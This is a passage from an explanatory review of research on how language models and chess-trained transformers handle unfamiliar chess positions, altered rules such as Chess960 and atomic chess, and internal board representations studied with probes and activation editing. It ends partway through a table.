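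This is a good argument, but the high number of checks on random boards weakens it. In an ordinary position, a model that never accounts for check will usually still suggest a legal move. On more than half of the random boards, the player is in check and only a few moves end it, so the same model will usually suggest an illegal one. Depending on the model, positions with the player in check accounted for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves on random boards.

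For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, check explains nearly everything. It played illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on only 0.9% of the others. Suppose it had exactly the same two error rates in a set where only 0.4% of positions involve a check, like the familiar one:

0.004 × 21.9% + 0.996 × 0.9% ≈ 1.0%

On the random boards, the same calculation gives about 12%. Most of the apparent decline could therefore come from the difference in the number of checks, even if the model follows the rules equally well on both sets. Models that did little reasoning declined by more than checks can explain. When all positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in random-move positions to 51.7% on random boards.

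The random-move positions give clearer evidence than the random boards, though the results are less dramatic. They have nearly all their pieces, a similar number of legal moves and few checks, yet Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% and Claude's from 2.2% to 17.0%. The player is in check in only 17 of the 500 positions. Failing on all 17 would account for 3.4 percentage points, well short of either increase. The theory in the previous section offers an explanation. A model that repeats a move from the same position in a recorded game gets a legal move without checking anything, but it can't do this when the position is new.

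Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% on random boards partly reflects failures to follow the required format, not only chess mistakes. Claude's answers were unreadable in 14.4% of cases, against less than 1% for every other model. Nearly all of these came from a limit of 1,024 tokens the researchers set for Claude. On 200 of the 500 random boards, it broke the instructions by reasoning in ordinary text and ran out of space. Pleiss and colleagues counted such an answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards falls to 54.3%, which is still very high.

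The researchers also used only FEN. Tokenizers may split a common FEN line into familiar chunks and an odd one into fragments, which would make strange boards harder to read even before the model has to choose a move. Pleiss and colleagues consider this dependence on notation part of the weakness they are measuring. But explaining why a particular suggestion failed would require separating misreading the board from misjudging it, which would take a test that presents positions in other formats too.

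The newest model tested came out in February 2026, and the tests did not let Claude or Gemini reason at length. The results are for models that answer more or less at once. People often get confident bad suggestions from models used this way, but these models can do better.

### Familiar boards with different rules

Another way to separate habit from difficulty is to keep the problem almost the same and change a rule, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. In the chess task, the model read a four-move opening in PGN and judged whether it was legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops started on each other's squares.

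In ordinary chess, 1. Nf3 is a legal first move because the knight on g1 can reach f3. When knights and bishops swap starting squares, White's knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3. The swap also makes 1. Ng3 legal, which it isn't in ordinary chess. The pieces still move the same way, so someone who follows each piece from its starting square should find both versions about equally easy.

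Wu and colleagues used 400 openings in each version. Half were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so guessing would score 50%. They also asked each model where the knights and bishops started, to check whether it understood the new setup. GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

| Correct judgements | Ordinary chess | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 87.8% | 53.6% |
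| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| PaLM-2 | 48.0% | 51.5% |

Only GPT-4 did well enough in ordinary chess for the comparison to mean much. It correctly identified where the pieces stood after the swap, but its judgements were no better than chance.

GPT-4's scores suggest that the new setup disrupted its usual answers but that it had no way to find the right ones. They show that it did not simply keep applying the ordinary rules. Every opening in the test is legal in exactly one of the two versions, so a model that ignored the swap would get the altered version wrong whenever it judged the ordinary game correctly. GPT-4 would then have scored about 26% on the altered version without step-by-step thinking and 12% with it.

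These results are from early 2023, and the task tests whether moves are legal, not whether they are good. A search turned up no rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. In a related test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed models pictures of starting positions in Western and Chinese chess with some pieces changed and asked them to count the pieces. Three models that reason before answering got more than 26% right, and two that do not got less than 10%. Low scores are hard to interpret because models that read images badly would also miscount.

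A closer successor uses atomic chess, a variant in which every capture also blows up the pieces around it. This can include a king, so one capture may end the game. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. They gave each position to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 twice, once under each set of rules. The board and notation were the same both times, so they can't explain a difference in the results.

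Under atomic rules, the models lost between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much of their estimated chance of winning. Higher reasoning effort narrowed but did not close the gap. When the researchers removed the explanation of the atomic rules, the models played much worse, which shows that they had been using it. In some of the written reasoning, the model correctly worked out that a move fails under atomic rules and then played it anyway.

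Co and Konuganti found no gap between atomic and ordinary chess when they compared positions that were not selected for a conflict between the two sets of rules. This suggests that the problem is specific to positions where the best ordinary move is wrong in atomic chess, as one would expect from a habit, and that atomic chess is not simply harder or less forgiving. The evidence is not conclusive, because selecting for conflict also picks out positions where atomic blunders are especially damaging. The selection also means that the ratios describe bad cases, and *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, which covers the same experiment, presents it as a way to measure the worst case instead of the average.

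### Human players

People also rely on familiar patterns. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were arranged at random. The usual explanation is that strong players remember groups of pieces, or chunks, that they have seen many times, and a random board contains few of them.

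In a 2008 study of how players look for moves, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous pattern that takes five moves and a less familiar one that takes three. The players found the famous pattern but generally missed the shorter mate when asked for something quicker. They said they were looking for other ideas, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they already knew. When a small change to the position ruled out the famous pattern, players of similar strength found the shorter mate.

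The players in the 2008 experiment behaved much like a language model that suggests a standard move and misses the better one, so a preference for familiar moves is not unique to models. The consequences differed, since the familiar mate still won the game, while the standard move in the early-queen trap loses it. It is also unclear whether weaker moves on random boards distinguish models from people. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions, and they say that players with limited time might also play worse.

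Good moves can be hard to find even for experienced players with time to think. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave 20 chess puzzles to five people rated between 1700 and 2400. Each person solved between 40% and 75% of them, and the four who reported their times averaged between two and seven minutes per puzzle. When a model misses the best move in a difficult position, the difficulty alone may explain the miss.

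Illegal moves are more likely to reflect a real difference between people and language models. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks on boards that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed both groups down, but both made errors less than 1% of the time with either kind of board. This suggests that people keep applying a rule correctly when something about the board is unfamiliar. But the unfamiliar part was how the pieces were drawn, and detecting a check is simpler than choosing a move. Nobody has measured how often people play illegal moves on the random boards. An experienced player would surely play a legal move more than 50% of the time, but would probably make some mistakes, because half the positions are in check and the player gets no warning.

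Even if the difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar positions is real, it may be specific to general language models rather than common to all transformers, since some transformers trained only on chess still make legal moves in very unusual positions.

### Comparing suggestions with popular moves

All of this evidence for habit is indirect. It shows that models do worse when positions are unfamiliar or the usual move is wrong. A direct test would check how often people have played a language model's suggested move in the same position. A search found no such study.

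The nearest thing to it is *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020), which compared about 155,000 moves generated by GPT-2, an early language model trained for this purpose on chess games, with about 188,000 human moves. The comparison was by type of piece:

| Share of moves | Human players | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 26.2% | 32.9% |
| Knight | 16.7% | 14.9% |
| Bishop | 15.0% | 12.4% |
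| Rook | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| Queen | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| King | 12.5% | 12.8% |

The number of moves per piece had a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups, so over many games the model moved each piece about as often as people do. It could still have chosen an unpopular move in every position.

Looking up individual moves would not settle the question either, because popular moves are often good. In the Ruy López position from the first section, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both suggested a6, the popular reply. So did Leela, which was trained without human games. In a tournament described in The Spectator's *LLM chess*, language models opened almost all their games with the Sicilian Defence, which is both very common and sound.

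A convincing test would need positions where the most popular move is not the best one. If a model copies familiar moves, it should choose the popular mistake more often than its general strength would predict, and more often still when the mistake is more popular. Amateur games would be a better source of such positions than the masters' database, where popular moves are rarely serious mistakes. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) estimates how human players' choices in several openings depend on how common a move has been, how well it scored the year before and what the top 50 players were doing. Researchers could apply the same analysis to a language model's suggestions, adding engine scores for the position to separate the effect of a move's popularity from that of its quality.

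One small experiment found contrary evidence. Parfenova took 25 puzzles and shifted a single king or pawn, keeping each position legal. The generated move changed in 96% of the altered positions, and the move with the highest probability changed in all of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model ignores the details of the board, because a model that repeated a stock move for similar-looking positions would often have given the same answer. It does not show that the model understood those details, because the experiment did not test whether the new moves were good, and a model that picked moves at random would also have changed most of its answers.

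## Chess-only models trained on known data

When a chatbot finds a good move in a strange position, outsiders cannot rule out that its training text contained that position or a very similar one. Researchers who train their own chess models know every position in the data. They can remove a whole class of positions before training and test the model on that class.

Results from chess-only models apply only partly to chatbots. These models are also transformers, but most have fewer than 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and they were trained only on chess. They usually receive positions in a format designed for chess, and many learned from a chess engine's evaluations instead of human games. They can show what a transformer is able to learn from chess data, but not what a chatbot learned from its mix of game records, textbooks and forum posts.

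### Positions removed before training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to pick the best move on a board. They started with about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with the move Stockfish rated best. They then removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, in which a player has either more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The model takes a FEN line as input and chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and it can choose an illegal one.

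| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Artificial boards with many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The two sets of puzzles give the fairest comparison because both usually have only one move that works at each step. The model did almost as well on kinds of board it had never seen, finding the entire solution in 54.7% of those puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. It made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unusual puzzles, each time moving a pinned piece and exposing the king. This mistake was rare, since 342 of the positions had a pinned piece.

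The fall from 56.3% to about 30% in game positions is harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has many ways to win, and when Stockfish rated several moves equally, the training data listed only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. The model could not have learned which one, and a different choice may have been just as good. Mészáros and colleagues measured agreement with Stockfish, not centipawn loss, so their figures do not distinguish harmless differences from blunders.

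The artificial boards hold the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights, with White to move. By a rough estimate, White has 60 legal moves, so a random pick from the model's 1,968 options would be legal about 3% of the time. The model's moves were legal 90.2% of the time. This is a strong result, but the test leaves out the hardest rules because Black has only a king, so White is never in check and never has a pinned piece. Move quality fell sharply, with only 13.8% of moves among Stockfish's ten best, about the share expected from random legal moves.

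### Replying to check without having seen one

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on Lichess games in which no check occurs, then tested them on the first check in other games. The training games contain no examples of a king under attack or a reply to check, but they do contain hints about king safety, since no player in them moves a king onto an attacked square.

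The test used pairs of boards with the same two moves available on both. A different move ended the check on each board, and the other left the king in check. A model that always favours the same move gets no pair right, and one that guesses gets about a quarter. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%, so these models had partly learned a rule that none of their training games showed in use. Models trained on all the games reached 93% to 97%.

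However, a model can be good at choosing among legal moves and still give much of its probability to illegal ones. In a related experiment, a model read games that included checks but was not trained to predict the replies to them. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Among the legal replies, it picked the move actually played almost as often as the fully trained model did.

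After Marosi and Antal restored the missing part of the training, about a million tokens were enough to shift roughly a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. A new model would have needed more than a hundred times as many tokens to learn to reply legally most of the time.

### Engine scores instead of human moves

The dataset that Mészáros and colleagues filtered comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind studied how well a transformer can play chess without searching. They took positions from ten million Lichess games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each one. They trained the model on the resulting 15.3 billion scores rather than on the players' moves. The model takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts the score. To choose a move,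 a program runs the model on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without looking ahead at the opponent's replies.

The early-queen position from the theory section shows how training on engine scores differs from copying people. If most beginners overlook the mate and play Nf6, next-token training on their games makes Nf6 more likely. The engine scores Nf6 at 0% because it loses at once, and g6 near 50%, regardless of how many people played either move. The engine also scores moves that nobody tried, so one position supplies about thirty training examples instead of one.

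A third option is to train only on the engine's best move, as Mészáros and colleagues did. The DeepMind researchers compared this with training on scores, using small models and 40 million examples for each method. The models trained on scores were about 250 Elo points stronger, so they would be expected to win roughly 81% of the points in a match against the others. The researchers suspect that the best move alone carries too little information, since it does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game.

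The largest model, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Strong players who reviewed its games found that one tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to programs. Few of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it must have learned something general about which moves work. But making one prediction per move still misses some of what calculation would find.

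The models could play well without knowing which moves are legal because, in normal play, a program gives them only legal moves to choose from. When the researchers let models choose among all 1,968 moves, those trained on best moves chose a legal one at least 99.5% of the time. Those trained on scores chose a legal move in 10.5% of puzzles and almost never in ordinary positions. Stockfish had scored only legal moves, so training never corrected these models' predictions for illegal ones.

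Repeated positions in the training data also lowered accuracy. The researchers kept only one copy of each position, although popular openings occur in huge numbers of games. When they restored the natural frequencies, a small model's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Much of the training then went to the same few openings. Ordinary game records have the same imbalance, so a model that learns from them trains mostly on familiar positions.

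### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible arrangements, including the usual one. The rules stay the same apart from some details of castling. Memorised openings lose most of their value, so the variant tests whether a player understands why the usual opening moves are good.

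The DeepMind researchers tried this with their smallest model, which has nine million parameters. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. The model could choose only legal moves, so illegal moves cannot explain the lower rating. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Mészáros and colleagues avoided that problem by having their model play both games against the same five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960, a difference of about 200 Elo points. The true difference may be larger, because Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. After those moves, many pieces have left their unusual starting squares, and the position looks more like one from ordinary chess.

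On Lichess, the same model had almost equal ratings, 1550 in very fast ordinary games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and lose as much strength as the model does in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates as usual. This explanation would fit the research on human players, but the ratings are weak evidence for it because they are based on 100 games each, in separate rating pools and against different kinds of opponent. The model played people in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games.

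The model's first moves from the 959 shuffled positions show a habit more directly:

| First move | Model | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | 360 | 150 |
| c4 | 335 | 117 |
| e4 | 70 | 148 |
| f4 | 44 | 124 |
| Another pawn move | 42 | 394 |
| A knight move | 74 | 26 |
| Illegal move | 34 | 0 |

The model played d4 or c4 in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish played one of those moves in 28%. In ordinary chess, d4 opens a path for the bishop on c1, but in Chess960 that bishop may start elsewhere. Stockfish's choices varied much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The usual starting position was only one of half a billion boards in the model's training data, so the habit presumably comes from the many other early positions in which d4 or c4 was the best move. Many of the model's choices may still have been good, since several first moves are often about equally strong.

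Horde changes the game much more, since White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing everything White has. The model played legal moves 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black. In a tournament against five levels of an engine built for chess variants, it came last, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues take its success with Black as a sign that it adapted to the new goal. A simpler explanation is that winning pawns is also good in ordinary chess, so what the model had learned there also worked in Horde.

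Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model learned rules that extend beyond its data but only partly adapted its strategy. The results on legality support the first conclusion well. They also support the second, but without centipawn losses, it is hard to tell how much worse the model's moves became.

### KinGPT and the mate puzzles

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with best moves. He compared it with ChessGPT, a general language model with three billion parameters that its developers trained further on games, puzzles, commentary and chess websites. He tested both on 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. The longer puzzles need several correct moves, so the set contains 600 positions.

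| Model | Training positions | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, Stockfish games | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both sets | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Mixed chess text | 27.9% | 83.7% |

Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains chess-trained language models' high scores on such benchmarks. KinGPT can only suggest moves, yet it beats a model more than a hundred times its size. In a wider comparison across 20 kinds of puzzle, it also found the first move more often than C1-4B, a chess-trained model with four billion parameters (70.3% to 53.6%). The puzzles came from the same categories but were not identical.

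This is a good argument against treating puzzle scores as proof of general chess understanding, since a narrow model can achieve them, but it does not show how ChessGPT finds its moves. KinGPT trained on millions of examples of one task, while ChessGPT's training covered many tasks. The smaller model could therefore score higher whether the larger one matches patterns, calculates or does some of both.

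The scores also don't show that KinGPT itself only matches patterns. Tang removed every test position from its training data, and it still played legal moves in 98.5% of the new positions. But he did not remove similar positions, and the same mating patterns recur throughout the Lichess puzzles. To tell whether KinGPT had remembered a pattern or learned a more general rule, he would have needed something like the altered boards that Mészáros and colleagues used.

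ChessGPT's sensitivity to its prompt is better evidence that its skill is fragile. Its developers had reported that accuracy on mate puzzles rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt stated how good the position was. Tang gave it the same kind of hint on his puzzles and measured a rise from 27.9% to only 30.5%. He suspects that the difficulty of the puzzles or the format of the prompt made the difference. (He also tested models with a program that checks their moves, an experiment that a later section describes.)

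### How much the training data explains

The gap between 81.7% and 2.2% may reflect the amount of training data as well as its type, so it does not show that a model must train on puzzles to solve them. KinGPT's puzzle set was 244 times as large as its set of positions from Stockfish games, and the puzzle model processed 20 times as many characters during training. If each position takes about 75 characters, the puzzle model saw every example around 500 times, while the Stockfish-game model saw every example around 6,000 times. A model that sees so few positions so often can memorise the answers without learning much that applies to other positions. The Stockfish-game model's 28.3% rate of legal moves suggests that it had not even learned how the pieces move.

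The DeepMind results show that enough ordinary game positions can teach a model to solve puzzles. A nine-million-parameter DeepMind model was trained on Stockfish's best moves in about 55 million positions from Lichess games. It solved 65.7% of a mixed set of puzzles, although it was smaller than KinGPT and had no special training on puzzles. The two tests used different puzzles, and the DeepMind model could choose only legal moves, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap between 65.7% and 2.2% is far too large to blame on the kind of position alone. Tang says only that his result raises the possibility that game positions are an inefficient way to learn puzzles. Training equally large models on equal numbers of puzzle and game positions would settle whether they are.

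Tang therefore disagrees with Mészáros and colleagues less about the evidence than about what to call it. Mészáros and colleagues rely mainly on whether a model makes legal moves in kinds of position that its training data lacked, while Tang relies on whether it finds the best moves in new positions of a familiar kind. A model can follow the rules on a board with three queens and still choose its opening moves by habit, as the model Mészáros and colleagues trained did in Chess960. They do interpret good puzzle scores differently, with Mészáros and colleagues treating success on unusual puzzles as a sign of adaptation and Tang holding that success on puzzles in general proves little. The unusual puzzles are stronger evidence because the training data contained no boards of those kinds, but a tactic with three queens can still resemble one with a single queen.

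Even the evidence on legal moves has limits. The model of Mészáros and colleagues played 99.36% legal moves in its Chess960 tournament. At that rate, if errors occur independently, the model would make an illegal move within its first 40 moves in nearly one game in four, much more often than an experienced human player would.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) deliberately tried to provoke illegal moves. They trained 24 models on lists of moves, and those trained on the most data played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test positions. Then they made each model play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A model trained by next-token prediction on 16 million Lichess games eventually played an illegal move in a little under 40% of these games. The figure rose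 to 67% when the games began with ten random moves by each side, and to 86% with thirty. This shows that a model can play almost entirely legal moves in familiar positions without having fully learned the rules. The result does not contradict the high rates of legal moves on unusual boards, because this model has to follow the pieces through the whole list of moves, which is harder than reading a FEN line.

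Training on more varied games did not prevent illegal moves. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model trained on Lichess games made illegal moves in 24% of games that began with ten random moves by each side. A model trained on ten million random games did so in 67%, even though it had trained only on random positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that training on good games teaches a model to concentrate its probability on a few sensible moves, which are also legal. A model trained on random games gives many moves similar probability, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable. Learning to play good moves can therefore keep a model from making illegal ones even where it has not fully learned the rules.

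## Studies of the board inside the network

A model can choose the same losing move for different reasons. In the early-queen position, a model that answers 3...Nf6 may have lost track of White's queen and placed it on d1, in which case the move would be fine. Or it may have the queen correctly on h5 and still produce the usual reply. The first problem calls for better information about the board, and the second for a better way to choose moves. A stronger, popular claim is that language models have no internal board at all, only text. Researchers can test these ideas by examining the numbers inside a network as it reads a game.

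### Reading the board with a probe

As a transformer processes text, each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. Without changing the network, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers, such as which piece stands on e4.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied this method to chess. He trained two small transformers to predict PGN text from 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, without giving them a board or any rules. The larger one has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a random sample of 100 of its games, none matched a game in the training data by the tenth move, so it was not replaying recorded games.

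The probing took three steps:

1. Karvonen ran the network on 10,000 games that it had not trained on and recorded the 512 activations from each layer.
2. For each of the 64 squares, he trained a classifier with 13 options: an empty square, or one of six types of piece for either side. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total. A classifier this simple is called a linear probe.
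3. He tested the probes on another 10,000 games that were new to both the network and the probes.

The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or one mistake in every four boards. The same procedure reached 74.7% on an untrained network, or about 16 mistakes per board. This is still far above chance, presumably because many squares are easy to guess, but only training can explain the wide gap between the two results.

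It matters that the probe is simple. A PGN record determines the position, so a powerful enough classifier could replay the game and find the board even if the network had not. Earlier work on Othello, where players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own, faced this objection. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games and read its board with nonlinear probes, which can do more computing than linear ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probes, rather than the network, may therefore have worked out the board.

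A change of labels later removed most of this doubt. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that a linear probe can read the Othello board if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Karvonen used the same kind of labels for chess.

### Editing the board

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations that represent the board and see whether the predicted moves change to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the input text stays the same, so if the predicted moves fit the altered board, the network must rely on its internal board.

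Karvonen tried this in 5,000 positions. In one of them, the model was about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 supplies a direction in the activations that corresponds to a pawn on that square, and he subtracted it:

new activations = old activations − α × (direction for "my pawn on c2")

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The PGN text still implied that the pawn was there. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether they would be legal on a board without the pawn. On that board, for example, White's queen could move from d3 to c2.

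| Moves by the 16-layer model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, the model often moved the piece that the altered board lacks, which explains the 40.5%. With the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on a board that existed only in its activations. This shows that a network trained only to predict text can represent a board. The edits were imprecise, since removing the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct. This may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

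The experiment tested only whether moves were legal. A model might use the queen's location to avoid moving another piece through that square, yet never check whether the queen can give checkmate. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that representing a position correctly does not imply understanding its consequences.

### Weak play in games that look weak

Karvonen also trained a probe to estimate the strength of the players. Using activations from moves 25 to 35, it distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had never seen a rating. But strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so an estimate of strength helps to predict the next one:

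p(move | game) = Σₛ p(s | game) × p(move | position, s)

where s is the player's strength. In the theory section's example of a shared mistake, 60% of beginners answered the early queen with Nf6 and 40% with g6. Suppose that only 2% of experts play Nf6 and the rest play g6. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that a beginner is playing, Nf6 gets a probability of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2% = 54.2% and becomes the model's favourite. If a beginner is only 10% likely, Nf6 gets 7.8%. The model could have every piece on the right square in both cases.

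Karvonen found signs of this effect when his model played Stockfish's weakest level, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. In half of the tests, the games began with 20 random moves.

| Score of the 16-layer model | Normal start | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Skill estimate raised | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Skill estimate lowered | 11.9% | 5.9% |

Random moves often leave one side with a winning position, but that alone would pull the score towards 50% and doesn't explain a fall to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the model continued these games as weak players would, even though it could play better. His skill probe had classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill. To raise the skill estimate, he averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's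 activations while it played. This restored half of the lost score.

The added numbers did not recover the other half of the lost score, so the unfamiliar positions probably caused real errors too. The numbers may also have helped in some way other than by changing the skill estimate, but they had little effect from the normal starting position, which suggests that they did not make the model stronger everywhere.

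Chatbots differ from this model because developers train them further to give useful answers, and users ask them for the best move. It is unclear how much of this imitation remains after that training. If some does, a user who pastes in a game full of beginners' mistakes may get a beginner's move. The same effect could have contributed to the weak results that Pleiss and colleagues found after random play. Although they supplied only a FEN line, a strange board can itself suggest weak players.

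### How a network can get the board wrong

Karvonen's probes show that his model represents the board internally, but not how it computes the board from the moves. Researchers have studied this question most closely in models that play Othello. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

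*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a group that included Karvonen, attributes both steps to many local rules of thumb. One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right because the move may have captured discs along the row. But the rule also applies when B4 or C4 still belongs to the opponent after the move, and later layers then have to correct the board.

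For the second step, the group found 610 units that respond almost exactly when certain lines of discs make a particular move legal. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played. This count is useful because corner moves are rarely possible early in a game.

A network built from such rules should make mistakes when an unusual arrangement causes several of them to fail together. This fits the pattern of errors in unfamiliar chess positions, but the evidence from Othello is limited. The Othello network's top-ranked move is illegal only about once in 10,000 cases, and the group could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact method. A reader of the report reasonably objected that any method might look like many local checks when a network has to run it in parallel. A network can also follow many local rules and still represent the board accurately, as the Othello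 network does.

In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on chess games in PGN computes the board position. Knowing the algorithm could help researchers predict which positions a model will represent incorrectly.

### Different routes to the same position

The moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 lead to the same position, so a model that reliably tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based a test on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, with taxi routes in Manhattan as their main example.

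Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a city. Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. On a scale where 1 means full consistency, a model trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

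The inconsistency mattered when trips did not go as usual. The researchers replaced some of the models' directions with random ones that were also possible:

| Share of directions replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trips, shortest-route model | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Valid trips, random-walk model | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest-route model gave good directions on ordinary trips but could not recover from a few odd turns, even though a probe could usually read the current location from the network. A model trained only on sensible chess games could fail in the same way after a strange move.

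Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two Othello models. After detours, the one trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on computer-generated games continued almost perfectly. They concluded that models learn more of the rules from random data. However, the championship model had learned from only about 133,000 games, less than a hundredth as many as the other model. Karvonen suspected that earlier researchers had little success with the championship model because it had seen so few games, not because the games were played by humans. He trained a model on 16 million human chess games and was able to read and edit the board inside it.

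### A board that the network does not use

The clearest evidence that a chess model can represent the board without using it to choose moves comes from Balogh and Jelasity, whose attempts to provoke illegal moves appear in the previous section. They also attached linear probes to their 24 models and tested an opponent that always chose the legal move that would make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have provoked many illegal moves. Against a model trained on 16 million Lichess games, it succeeded in only about 6% of games, compared with 10.7% for an opponent that moved at random.

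Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the models' illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe reads, as they might be if a model had misplaced a piece. For a model trained on ten million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves that the opponent provoked were legal on that board. The other 86% were illegal there too, so the network contained the information needed to reject them. For a model trained on only 500,000 random games, the share that were legal rose to 39%, which suggests that misplaced pieces matter more when a model has had less training.

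Training a model to predict the board along with the next token did not help much either. Against the opponent that was best at provoking illegal moves, the model trained on ten million random games failed in 97.2% of games without this extra training and in 97.6% with it.

These results seem to contradict Karvonen's, in which editing the board changed the moves. The likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Karvonen also edited his smaller model one layer at a time and measured how many of its moves were legal on the altered board:

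| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
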